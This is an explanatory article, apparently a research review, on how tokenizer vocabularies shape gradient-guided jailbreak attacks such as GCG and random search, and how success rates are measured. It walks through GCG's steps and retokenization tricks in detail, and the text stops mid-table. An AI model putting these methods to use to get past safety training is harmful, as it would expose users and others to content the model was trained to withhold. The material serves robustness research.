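# How tokenizer design affects adversarial prompts and the defences against them

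## Tokenizers and adversarial prompts

A tokenizer is a program that splits text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The language model computes with these numbers, and the tokenizer turns the numbers it outputs back into text. Developers choose the vocabulary before they train the model and seldom change it afterwards.

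An adversarial prompt is an input built to make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. People write many such prompts by hand, in ordinary language. Others come from a computer search. The best-known searches swap one token at a time and keep the swaps that bring the model closer to complying. These searches can only try tokens in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer determines which swaps are possible. It also affects the input to a defender's filter if the filter counts or scores tokens.

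In January 2026, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues called tokenizer design a "hidden attack surface" and a "governance decision" in *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*. If they are right, developers could make models somewhat safer by choosing tokenizers differently, which few have tried.

### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method from 1994. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to splitting words. BPE starts from single characters, counts how often each adjacent pair of symbols occurs in a training text, joins the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats.

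Their sample code runs on a corpus of four words: "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. Each word ends with an end-of-word mark, here an underscore. Ten letters and the mark make eleven starting symbols. The first three merges go like this:

| Merge | Pair joined | Occurrences | "newest" becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | n e w es t _ |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | n e w est _ |
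| 3 | est + _ | 9 | n e w est_ |

At the first step, "s + t" and "t + _" also occur nine times, and the code breaks the tie by taking the pair that it processed first. The vocabulary now has fourteen entries. Its size equals the number of starting symbols plus the number of merges, so a developer only has to choose the number of merges.

Given the word "lowest", which the corpus does not contain, this tokenizer applies its merges in order and returns four tokens: l, o, w, est_. This is the canonical tokenization, the sequence the tokenizer produces. The vocabulary also contains the smaller pieces, so l, o, w, es, t, _ spells the same word. Splitting a text into a valid sequence other than the canonical one is called retokenization. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) describes attackers who search for splits that break a model's safety training without changing any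 letters.

WordPiece and Unigram are two common alternatives to BPE. WordPiece also merges pairs, but Alqahtani and colleagues explain that it picks them by a likelihood score instead of a raw count. Instead of merging pairs, Unigram removes pieces that contribute little to the likelihood of the training text, and it allows several valid splits of one word.

Before merging, most tokenizers cut the text into chunks, a step called pre-tokenization, and they never merge across a cut. Sennrich and colleagues cut at word boundaries, for speed. Many current models use a pattern-matching rule instead; *Incremental BPE Tokenization* (2026) lists DeepSeek-3.2, gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3 among them, while Gemma 3 has a simpler rule about spaces. Small differences in these rules change the tokens a good deal. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, report that Qwen's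 tokenizer makes every digit its own token, whereas MiniMax's allows groups of up to three digits. The number 2026 is therefore four tokens for Qwen and two groups for MiniMax.

The toy tokenizer above has no entry for "k" or for any Chinese character. Real tokenizers avoid this gap by working with bytes, the numbers from 0 to 255 in which computers store text. A byte-level tokenizer starts its merges from the 256 byte values, so it can encode any text. For example, Qwen3.8 has no token for the rare character 讷, so it uses tokens for pieces of the character's three-byte code. Because the merges work on bytes, a single token may hold part of a character.

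Byte fallback is a slightly different arrangement. The vocabulary starts from whole characters and keeps 256 byte entries in reserve, so an emoji that is missing from the vocabulary usually turns into four separate byte tokens. (Zhang and colleagues speak of "fallback" in byte-level tokenizers too, whenever a character breaks into its bytes.)

The last term is fertility, the average number of tokens per word. Meister (2026) treats it as a standard measure in *TokEval*, a suite of tests for tokenizers. Three merges reduce the toy corpus's sixteen words from 95 symbols to 68, lowering fertility from 5.9 to 4.25. For languages that do not put spaces between words, such as Thai, *Tokka-Bench* (2026) counts tokens per character instead. Under the same tokenizer, fertility varies widely between scripts. Alqahtani and colleagues give the example of a single Arabic word meaning "and they will recognize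 it", which takes eleven tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, trained on English, and three with Llama 3.1's.

### Adversarial suffixes and what an attacker can see

An adversarial suffix is a string of perhaps twenty tokens that an attacker adds to the end of a request the model refuses. The attacker leaves the request itself unchanged and uses a program to adjust the added tokens until the model becomes likely to open its reply with words of agreement. The suffix often looks like gibberish because the search doesn't reward good English. The attacker hopes that a reply which opens with agreement will go on to comply, but Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) point out in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* that a model may produce the agreeable opening and then refuse anyway.

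How an attacker can search for a prompt depends on their access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights, for example from downloading an open-weight model, and can compute gradients, which measure how a small change in each input would change the output. A black-box attacker can only send and receive text. Nurlanov and colleagues study what they call a gray-box attacker, who can query the model and see its logits (the raw scores it gives every possible next token) but has neither weights nor gradients. A black-box attacker often optimises a prompt on an open source model and hopes that it will transfer to the target.

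Someone who runs the model can feed it any sequence of tokens, including sequences its tokenizer would never produce, while someone using a chat window sends characters that the provider's tokenizer splits into tokens. The provider can also replace that tokenizer, so an outside attacker cannot count on token boundaries staying the same. For example, Anthropic changed the tokenizer when it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, and the same input now takes roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before, depending on the type of content.

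Gradient-guided search was used to attack text classifiers before it was used on chatbots. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used it to fool a classifier that read text one character at a time. It represented each input symbol as a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 at the current symbol and 0 everywhere else. The gradient then has an entry for every symbol that could go in that position, and subtracting the current symbol's entry from a candidate's estimates how much the swap would raise the model's error. This estimate needs only one backward pass, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) explains, whereas an exact answer would require running the model once for every possible swap. In 2019, Wallace and colleagues used the same idea to find universal triggers, short sequences that cause errors on many different inputs. According to *Adversarial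 Attacks and Defense on Texts* (2020), these triggers caused targeted errors in sentiment analysis and could push a reading-comprehension system towards an answer chosen by the attacker. AutoPrompt, in 2020, used gradients to choose the words of prompts that extract knowledge from a language model. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which applies the same kind of search to chat models that developers have trained to refuse. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces GCG directly to the 2019 triggers, and most later suffix attacks are variations on GCG. Between 2017 and 2023, the unit of the search grew from a character to a token, and the list of candidates for each position grew with it.

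### What a success rate measures

Researchers compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the attack yields a response that a judge classifies as harmful. The judge is usually a program, and different programs can classify the same response differently. In 2023 the common method was to check the response for refusal phrases. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), following the GCG paper, counted an attack as successful if the response contained none of about thirty expressions such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so even nonsense could count as a success. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that judging by refusal phrases overestimates success compared with judging by meaning.

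The size of the gap is visible in a study by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They ran GCG with twenty-token suffixes on 50 harmful requests against three small open-weight models and scored the outcome in three ways:

| Judge | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase | 34% | 90% | 74% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 4% | 36% | 24% |
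| Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT scoring rules | 18% | 34% | 28% |

StrongREJECT scores a reply on whether it refuses and, if it doesn't, on how specific and convincing it is. With 50 requests, each request changes a rate by two points, and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the full experiment, so small gaps in the table mean little. The gaps between the first row and the others are larger. Anyone comparing a 2023 figure for one model with a 2026 figure for another could easily mistake the effect of a different judge for an effect of the tokenizer.

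Results in little-used languages need particular care because they feature in many arguments about scripts and tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also translated the requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani. Of the eight attacks they tested, this one had the highest success rate when scored by phrase matching (96.0%) and the lowest when scored by the StrongREJECT rules (2.7%). In 31 of the 50 Vicuna replies they read, the model had merely translated the request back into English.

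The number of attempts also matters. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 requests 100 times each, without any attack and at an ordinary randomness setting. Phrase matching counted all 50 requests as successes, and the StrongREJECT rules counted half. From their own informal reading of the replies, they put the success rate at 42%.

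Some researchers instead count an attack as successful only if the prompt works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) shows that the success rate of the same attack can drop sharply when ten successes are required instead of one, because the stricter count excludes prompts that worked by luck. Shared benchmarks such as HarmBench (2024) help in part by supplying common requests and a common judge, but *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that HarmBench still lets researchers choose which variant of an attack to report.

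### Vocabulary sizes

Much of the attack literature concerns models from 2023 and 2024. The vocabulary sizes for these models, in the upper part of the table below, come from Nurlanov and colleagues. For newer models, *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) collects the sizes listed in official configuration files, and Zhang and colleagues counted the entries that three recent tokenizers use.

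| Model | Vocabulary size | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 32,000 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100,263 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| Baichuan2 | 125,696 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| Llama 3 | 128,256 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| Qwen (first generation) | 151,643 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| Gemini Pro | 256,000 | Nurlanov and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 129,280 | *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* |
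| MiniCPM5-2B | 130,560 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 200,061 | Zhang and colleagues |
| gpt-oss | 201,088 | *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* |
| Llama 4 | 202,048 | *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* |
| Qwen3.8 | 248,077 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemma 4 | 262,144 | *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* |

Published vocabulary sizes for the same model often disagree slightly. Developers tend to pad the model's internal tables to a convenient length, and some sources count the padding. Qwen3.8 has 248,320 rows, of which 243 correspond to no token. For the related Qwen 3.6, *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) measured 248,044 entries against an official 248,320. The gpt-oss tokenizer has 201,088 entries according to its configuration file, 200,019 according to *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim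 and colleagues, 2026), and 199,998 according to *Incremental BPE Tokenization*. These discrepancies, about one percent at most, are too small to affect any argument about attacks, but the eightfold difference between Llama 2 and Gemma 4 might affect one.

Vocabulary size is also a crude description of a tokenizer, since two vocabularies of equal size can give an attacker quite different tokens to work with. Tokka-Bench finds that Gemma 3, with about 262,000 tokens, and gpt-oss, with about 200,000, average nearly the same amount of text per token (4.30 and 4.25 bytes). Kimi K2, with 164,000, averages 3.19 bytes because so much of its vocabulary goes to Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

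### The case for a hidden attack surface

*Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* is a position paper that mainly argues that developers should treat the tokenizer as a modelling decision. It says that most developers inherit a tokenizer from an earlier model without checking whether it suits the new purpose, and that they should test, document and sometimes redesign it together with the model. Its one paragraph on attacks names adversarial token sequences, prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads) and homographs, which are characters that look alike but have different codes, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic "a". The paper recommends that developers include the tokenizer in adversarial testing, handle special tokens with care, and keep audited versions.

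Alqahtani and colleagues cite two earlier papers, from 2024 and 2025, as evidence for the claim about attacks, but report no success rates and no comparison between tokenizers. They say that their paper contains no new experiments and that readers should take its claims as hypotheses.

The phrase about governance rests on other grounds. A tokenizer affects how long a text becomes, how much training costs, how well a model handles typing errors, and how much more a Burmese speaker pays than an English speaker for the same sentence. The eight papers tabulated in support deal with matters of this sort. None of them tests a jailbreak, so the argument about cost and fairness doesn't show whether a different vocabulary would stop any adversarial suffix.

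A few people choose the tokenizer early, and any flaw in the vocabulary then stays in place through training and deployment. Meta kept essentially the same tokenizer from Llama 1 to Llama 2 and didn't replace it until Llama 3. If some tokenizers make attacks harder, adopting one is much easier at the start of a project than after the model exists.

There is also some support for the suggestion of neglect. Meister writes that developers usually choose a tokenizer by a few rules of thumb, such as vocabulary size and compression, and rarely revisit the choice. Her own suite is meant to widen the range of tests, but none of its six families of metrics measures resistance to attack. In *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026) list the effects of tokenizers that researchers study, from prices in different languages to arithmetic and robustness to noise. The list, which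 they describe as incomplete, does not include jailbreaks.

Researchers may have had good reason to neglect the tokenizer, because it may matter little compared with safety training. Comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3 cannot show how much the tokenizer matters, because Meta changed the training data and the refusal training as well as the vocabulary.

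## How vocabulary size enters a gradient-guided search

However, some of the tokenizer's effect follows from the attack algorithm alone. GCG is a short algorithm, and the vocabulary size, |V|, enters it at specific points. Researchers still use GCG. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (October 2026), for example, uses it as the representative token-level attack.

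### One step of the algorithm

The attacker begins by writing a target string, the opening of the reply they want. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* this is "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request. Without the restatement, a suffix could get the model to begin with "Sure" simply by changing the subject, for example by asking for a joke. The attack then tries to minimise a loss:

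L = −log p(target string | request, suffix)

The probability of the string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. If a target has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the product is 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. The suffix typically starts as a row of exclamation marks. With the standard settings and a suffix of 20 tokens, one step of GCG goes like this:

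1. **Gradient.** The program runs the model once forwards and once backwards. The result is a table with a row for each of the 20 suffix positions and a column for each vocabulary entry. Each number estimates how the loss would change if that token took that position.
2. **Shortlist.** In each row, the program keeps the k = 256 tokens with the most negative numbers.
3. **Random batch.** It builds B = 512 new suffixes. For each one it picks a position at random, then a random token from the shortlist for that position.
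4. **Exact evaluation.** It runs the model forwards on every suffix in the batch and computes the true loss.
5. **Greedy update.** It keeps the suffix with the lowest loss and starts again from there.

A standard run has 500 steps and therefore 256,000 exact evaluations.

AutoPrompt works almost the same way, but it picks one position before each step and tries swaps only there. This restriction makes it much less effective. The GCG paper reports that, with the same number of evaluations, GCG made Vicuna 7B output an exact harmful string in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%.

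An attacker can also optimise one suffix against several models by adding their gradient tables. This only works if the models share a tokenizer, because each column has to represent the same token in every table.

### The first-order estimate

GCG's gradient table rests on the same estimate as HotFlip, which is a straight-line approximation. The model represents each token by an embedding, a list of numbers, here E_x for the current token and E_v for its possible replacement. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, write the estimated change in loss as

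L(v) − L(x) ≈ (E_v − E_x) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the current embedding. Multiplying ∇L by the table of embeddings gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. E_x is the same for all candidates at a position, so the ranking depends only on E_v · ∇L.

The gradient estimate can be wrong because the loss isn't a straight line. Suppose an embedding is a single number e, the current token is at e = 0, and the loss is 5 − 2e + e². The slope at 0 is −2. For a token at e = 0.5, the estimated change is −1, close to the true change of −0.75. For a token at e = 3, the estimated change is −6, but the true change is +3. The ranking therefore puts the distant token first, although it increases the loss.

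*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces GCG's inefficiency partly to this error. The estimate leaves out a part of the loss that depends on the distance between the two embeddings, and when that distance is large, the omission can put the candidate swaps in the wrong order. The paper compares the predicted and true rankings of shortlisted swaps over 640 samples, using a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The coefficient was 0.044, and adding a penalty for distance raised it to 0.285.

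The score can also favour a distant token over one that lies in a better direction, a problem that Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *TAO-Attack*. It multiplies the distance a swap moves the embedding by the cosine of the angle between that move and the downhill direction. A token three units away at 60 degrees to the downhill direction scores 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and so beats a token one unit away in exactly the right direction, which scores 1. Xu and colleagues therefore rank candidates by direction first and consider step size afterwards.

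The gradient is still useful, though. Even with an agreement of only 0.044 *within* the shortlist, the shortlist itself may be much better than a random sample of the vocabulary. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) examined this more closely while using GCG for a harmless purpose, finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B. Among swaps drawn from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens at each position, helpful ones were almost as common in the lower ranks as at the top, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Among swaps drawn from the entire vocabulary, better-ranked tokens helped more often. The gradient also undervalued many useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

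So the shortlist is a rough filter that contains a few very good swaps, and the exact evaluation has to find them. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) calls the gradient "a rather weak signal" and tests a search without it. This search first tries one random token in every position, then concentrates on the position where the loss fell most. On Vicuna 7B, it needed about 30% fewer evaluations than the original GCG. The same method with the gradient included roughly halved the number.

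### The arithmetic of a larger vocabulary

With |V| tokens and 20 positions, there are |V|^20 possible suffixes. This number is so large that it is easier to give its base-2 logarithm, in bits. Each suffix has 20 × (|V| − 1) neighbours, which differ from it in exactly one token, and GCG moves to one of them at every step. The table uses the vocabulary sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro. It also includes a suffix of 80 single bytes for comparison, since 20 tokens of ordinary text come to roughly 80 bytes.

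| Suffix | Possible suffixes | Single-swap neighbours | Share on the shortlist | Share evaluated per step (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | 299 bits | 639,980 | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 20 tokens, vocabulary of 128,256 | 339 bits | 2,565,100 | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| 20 tokens, vocabulary of 256,000 | 359 bits | 5,119,980 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 80 bytes | 640 bits | 20,400 | 100% | 2.5% |

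The shortlist holds 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps regardless of vocabulary size, so with a vocabulary eight times larger, GCG considers an eighth of the share of possible swaps that it did before.

The byte suffix shows that the search space can grow while the number of neighbours shrinks. There are vastly more strings of 80 bytes than of 20 tokens, because most byte strings are nonsense that no short sequence of tokens would spell. Yet each byte string has only 80 × 255 neighbours. A shortlist of 256 per position would include every possible byte, so the gradient would not narrow the choice, and 40 batches of 512 would test every neighbour exactly. Testing every neighbour with the 256,000-token vocabulary takes 10,000 batches. However, a byte swap changes much less of the text than a token swap, so the byte search may need more steps. Experiments on models that read bytes are needed to determine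 whether having fewer neighbours to test outweighs any extra steps.

GCG needs some kind of filter because testing every neighbour of a suffix would take too long. Li and colleagues report that 500 steps of GCG against Llama 2 7B with a batch of 512 take 49 minutes, or about six seconds a step. At that speed, a single update that tested every neighbour would take two hours with Llama 2's vocabulary and sixteen hours with a vocabulary of 256,000. The filter's quality therefore matters more as the vocabulary grows.

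### Why a larger space need not be harder to search

The 60 extra bits between the first and third rows do not necessarily add security, as they would for a password with one right answer. Many different suffixes may work for a given request, and their number can grow along with the space. If one suffix in a billion works under both vocabularies, an attacker who guesses at random needs the same number of guesses on average. All three spaces are also far too large to exhaust. A full GCG run evaluates about 2^18 suffixes out of at least 2^299.

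An attacker can also easily make up the difference in bits by adding four tokens to the suffix. There are as many 24-token suffixes from the smaller vocabulary as 20-token suffixes from the larger one. One of the variants that Li and colleagues test uses 40 tokens.

The nominal size of the search space also overstates how many meaningfully different suffixes it contains. Vocabularies contain many near-duplicates, such as a word with and without a capital letter or a leading space. If a developer doubled a vocabulary by giving every token an almost identical twin, the number of neighbours would double and a 20-token suffix would gain 20 bits, but the attacker could achieve nothing new. The twins would also crowd the shortlist, because a token and its twin would get similar scores. Some positions in the suffix also add little. *Mask-GCG* (2025) learns which suffix tokens have little effect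 and removes them while keeping the attack effective. If five of the 20 tokens did nothing, a suffix from the 32,000-token vocabulary would effectively have 224 bits to vary.

Successful suffixes are still rare enough that finding one takes a search. Ciosek and colleagues appended a completely random suffix to each request and got harmful responses to between 0 and 8% of requests, depending on the model and the test set. Even these rates overstate the effect of the random suffixes. On the HarmBench requests, Llama 2 7B complied with 8% when a random suffix was added, but it had complied with 40 of 320 (12.5%) with no suffix at all.

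An attacker's main concern with a larger vocabulary is that GCG evaluates a smaller share of the neighbours. Whether this hurts the attack depends on how useful the additional tokens are. If they are as useful as the old ones, a batch of 512 contains just as many good swaps as before. The attack might even improve, because the best 256 tokens from a larger pool would have better scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, the cut-off for the best 256 would lie 2.4 standard deviations from the average with 32,000 tokens and 3.1 with 256,000. But more of the selected tokens would also have extreme scores only because their embeddings are far away, where the estimate is least reliable. We can't tell from arithmetic alone which effect is larger.

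For a rough idea of a bad case, suppose a vocabulary grows from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, all 224,000 new tokens are useless, and the gradient ranks them no differently from the old ones. Seven-eighths of every shortlist and batch would then be wasted, leaving about 32 useful tokens in a shortlist of 256 and 64 useful candidates in a batch of 512. Li and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 2 7B with both the larger and the smaller pair of sizes. The attack success rate, which they average from the graded scores of two judge models, was 65.5% with the larger pair and 58.2% with the smaller. On that model, adding the useless tokens would therefore lower the success rate by about seven percentage points, and the attacker would need eight times the computing power to recover them. The loss could be greater if the gradient favoured the useless tokens, and it could differ on a model with stronger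 refusal training.

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, give another reason to expect a gradual effect. They attacked Pythia and Qwen2.5 models of many sizes, mostly ones they had trained to classify text, for example as spam. GCG's success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power, including against models they had trained to resist the attack. If that holds for chat models, a vocabulary that makes each step less productive would increase the computing power an attack needs, but wouldn't stop it at any particular point.

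The size of the search space may set a limit on one task, forcing a model to output an exact string. Hayase and colleagues did this to GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct with 20-token prompts. They succeeded for 97.9% of target strings that were no longer than the prompt, but success dropped sharply for longer ones. They suggest that a short prompt may have too few degrees of freedom to encode a long target. When they doubled the prompt to 40 tokens, they succeeded on all 39 of the long targets that had failed before. But they also doubled the budget, and their method starts from copies of the target string, which could not fit in a 20-token prompt. Even if capacity was the reason, prompt length affects it much more than vocabulary size does. Doubling the length doubles the number of bits a prompt can encode, while making the vocabulary eight times larger raises it by a fifth.

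### Where the computing time goes

Vocabulary size matters mainly in steps 1 and 2, which take little compute. The GCG paper calls the forward evaluations "by far the dominant computation", and timings from Li and colleagues support this. Their runs against Llama 2 7B took 7 minutes with a batch of 64 and 49 minutes with a batch of 512. If every evaluation takes equally long, everything else, including the gradient, took about one minute in each run.

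Scoring the whole vocabulary takes only a small part of that minute. Llama 2 7B has embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so scoring 32,000 tokens at 20 positions takes about 2.6 billion multiplications, while processing a single token takes around 7 billion. With a vocabulary of 256,000, scoring would take as much computation as processing three tokens, and the model processes more than 10,000 in each step. A larger vocabulary also slows the forward passes slightly, because the model has to compute a probability for every vocabulary entry at each token of the target string, but neither effect would deter an attacker.

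Researchers have reduced the computation in different steps. Li and colleagues reduce the number of exact evaluations. Besides penalising distance, they sample the best-ranked swaps more often and never test the same suffix twice, whereas GCG repeats a suffix about 6% of the time. With 32,000 evaluations, they got about the same result against Llama 2 7B as GCG did with 256,000. An earlier method, probe sampling, uses a small draft model to screen the batch before the target model sees it. In Li and colleagues' tests, it reduced the 49 minutes to 12 but found worse suffixes.

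Ciosek and colleagues instead remove the backward pass. They train a simple linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations partway through a forward pass, and use the prediction to build the shortlist. The rest of GCG is unchanged, so the program still scores every vocabulary entry and chooses the winner by exact evaluation. On three open-weight models from 2023 to 2025 (Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B), this produced suffixes roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast, with similar success rates. However, the formula has to be retrained for each model and kind of request, using data from ordinary GCG runs with exact gradients.

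A speed-up of that size is hard to reconcile with the timings above. If removing the backward pass makes an attack 1.5 to 3 times as fast, that pass must have taken between a third and two-thirds of the time, but it took only about 2% in the Llama 2 timings with a batch of 512. The two groups used different code and settings, so the share probably depends heavily on both. The result still fits the other evidence that GCG doesn't need an accurate gradient. A predicted gradient works about as well because it only has to get enough good swaps onto the shortlist.

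### The round trip through text

So far the search has treated any sequence of tokens as a valid suffix. But if the attacker has to send text, the provider's tokenizer may split the suffix differently. In the four-word example earlier, the vocabulary contains both "es" and "t", and a search could well place them side by side. The tokenizer always merges them into "est", so the model would receive one token instead of the two the attacker optimised. In an example from Hayase and colleagues, a search finds "abc" followed by "def", but the tokenizer splits "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef".

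Most attack programs deal with this by converting each candidate to text and back, and dropping it if the tokens have changed. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes this rule in GCG, along with an exception. If every candidate in a batch would change, the program keeps them all, since otherwise it would have nothing to evaluate.

The usual test checks only the suffix, so it misses merges at the suffix's edges. The last letters of the request can merge with the first token of the suffix, and the last token of the suffix can merge with the formatting that follows the user's message. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for this kind of research, tokenizes the whole conversation instead. In 3,000 GCG runs with 750,000 candidates, this caught 2% more unreachable sequences than existing programs did. The difference affected 94% of the runs, and in some cases up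 to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older test were impossible to send as text. An evaluation that skips the stricter test may therefore count suffixes that would work only for someone who can feed tokens directly into the model.

Hayase and colleagues instead re-split every candidate before scoring it, so the search uses the loss of the sequence that the model will actually receive, even if that differs from the one the search proposed. They had to re-split twice, because they screened candidates for GPT-3.5 on Mistral 7B, which has a different tokenizer. They "did not notice any impact on the success rate". This remark about their own search method appears in an appendix, without figures, but it suggests that the constraint does little harm when the search takes it into account from the start.

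Because of the round trip, a larger vocabulary can also remove options from the search. Suppose a developer extends a BPE vocabulary with more merges and keeps all the old tokens. Every old suffix still exists as a token sequence, but some of these sequences now spell text that the new merges join together, so an attacker who can only send text can no longer produce them. It is unclear whether the constraint gets tighter overall, because a larger vocabulary has more merges but also far more pairs of tokens that no merge affects.

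## Attack success across models with different vocabularies

Chat models have vocabularies of very different sizes, so researchers can attack several models and compare the results. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) attacked ten open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 with the same 300 HarmBench requests. The paper focuses on a filter for unusual text, but it also reports how often each attack succeeded without the filter and lists every model's tokenizer.

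### Ten models and three vocabulary sizes

Three of their attacks are useful here. The first is GCG with its standard settings. The second is a random search, which randomly swaps tokens in a 25-token suffix and keeps a swap if it makes the desired reply more likely. It needs no gradients, but it wraps the request in a long handwritten template. In the third, PAIR, another language model rewrites the request in ordinary language, so the attack doesn't search the target's vocabulary.

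| Model | Vocabulary size | GCG | Random search with template | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 36% | 82% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 28% | 96% | 2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 32,000 | 70% | 98% | 19% |
| Starling 7B | 32,002 | 61% | 96% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,000 | 9% | 95% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,000 | 10% | 97% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 128,000 | 1% | 95% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 128,000 | 24% | 94% | 15% |
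| Gemma 7B | 256,128 | 14% | 46% | 9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 256,128 | 32% | 94% | 27% |

(The figure for Llama 3 leaves out 256 special tokens.)

GCG's success rate does not fall steadily as vocabulary size increases. It averages 49% for the smallest vocabulary, 11% for the middle one and 23% for the largest. The attack succeeded on about a third of requests against the two Llama 2 models and about a tenth against Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose vocabularies are four times as large. But Gemma 2 2B, whose vocabulary is eight times the size of Llama 2's, is about as vulnerable as the Llama 2 models.

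Attack success also varies widely between models with the same tokenizer. Meta released Llama 3.2 1B and 3B together, but GCG's success rate was 1% on one and 24% on the other. With 300 requests, each rate has a margin of error of at most about six percentage points, so random variation in the choice of requests can't explain the gap.

Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 13B make an even closer comparison. Vicuna's developers fine-tuned Llama 2's base model on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT, so the two models have the same tokenizer and architecture. Boreiko and colleagues included Vicuna as an example of a model with poor safety. GCG succeeded on 70% of requests against Vicuna and 28% against Llama 2 13B. The 42-point difference comes from fine-tuning alone, and it is larger than the difference between the average rates for any two vocabulary sizes.

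The PAIR column is a useful control because PAIR's search does not use the target model's vocabulary, so vocabulary size cannot affect it. PAIR did best on Starling, Gemma 2 2B and Vicuna, where GCG also did well, and among the Llama 3 models both attacks did best on the 3B version. Much of the variation in the GCG column therefore probably reflects how readily each model complies with harmful requests in general.

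Llama 2 is the exception, because GCG succeeded about three times as often against the Llama 2 models as against the two 8B models from the Llama 3 family, while PAIR succeeded about equally rarely against both groups. This is the best evidence in the table for an effect of vocabulary size, although PAIR's rates are so close to zero here that they could hide real differences in safety training. Boreiko and colleagues suggest another explanation, that Meta may have trained Llama 3.1 on adversarial inputs, which would make it more resistant to gibberish, and so to GCG, whatever its vocabulary. They noticed that the token pairs in successful random-search suffixes were more common for Llama 3.1 8B than for Llama 2 7B.

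### Attacks that don't use gradients

Random search succeeded on 94% to 97% of requests against the Llama 3 family and on 82% against Llama 2 7B. This suggests that Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is not too large to search, because a large vocabulary should hinder random search more than GCG, which uses gradients to narrow the choice of tokens. Llama 3 8B looks much safer than Llama 2 7B when attacked with GCG, but less safe when attacked with random search.

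Random search had a low success rate only on Gemma 7B (46%), which has one of the largest vocabularies. Boreiko and colleagues found that the search quickly succeeded in making the desired opening very likely, but that the model often refused immediately afterwards. They saw this behaviour only when they gave Gemma a system prompt with safety instructions. For the results in the table, they gave every model the safety prompt written for Llama 2.

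These results are harder to interpret because the hand-written template may account for much of the attack's success. RAILS, which Nurlanov and colleagues introduced in January 2026, uses no such template. It starts from a random string, tries 1,024 random changes at each iteration and keeps the best. It needs the model's logits but not its gradients. The table gives its results when the attacker optimises directly against the target, along with vocabulary sizes from the same paper.

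| Model | Vocabulary size | GCG | RAILS | Average iterations to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 43.9% | 90.2% | 173 |
| Vicuna 7B | 32,000 | 90.2% | 100% | 12 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 125,696 | 78.0% | 100% | not given |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 9.0% | 92.7% | 61 |
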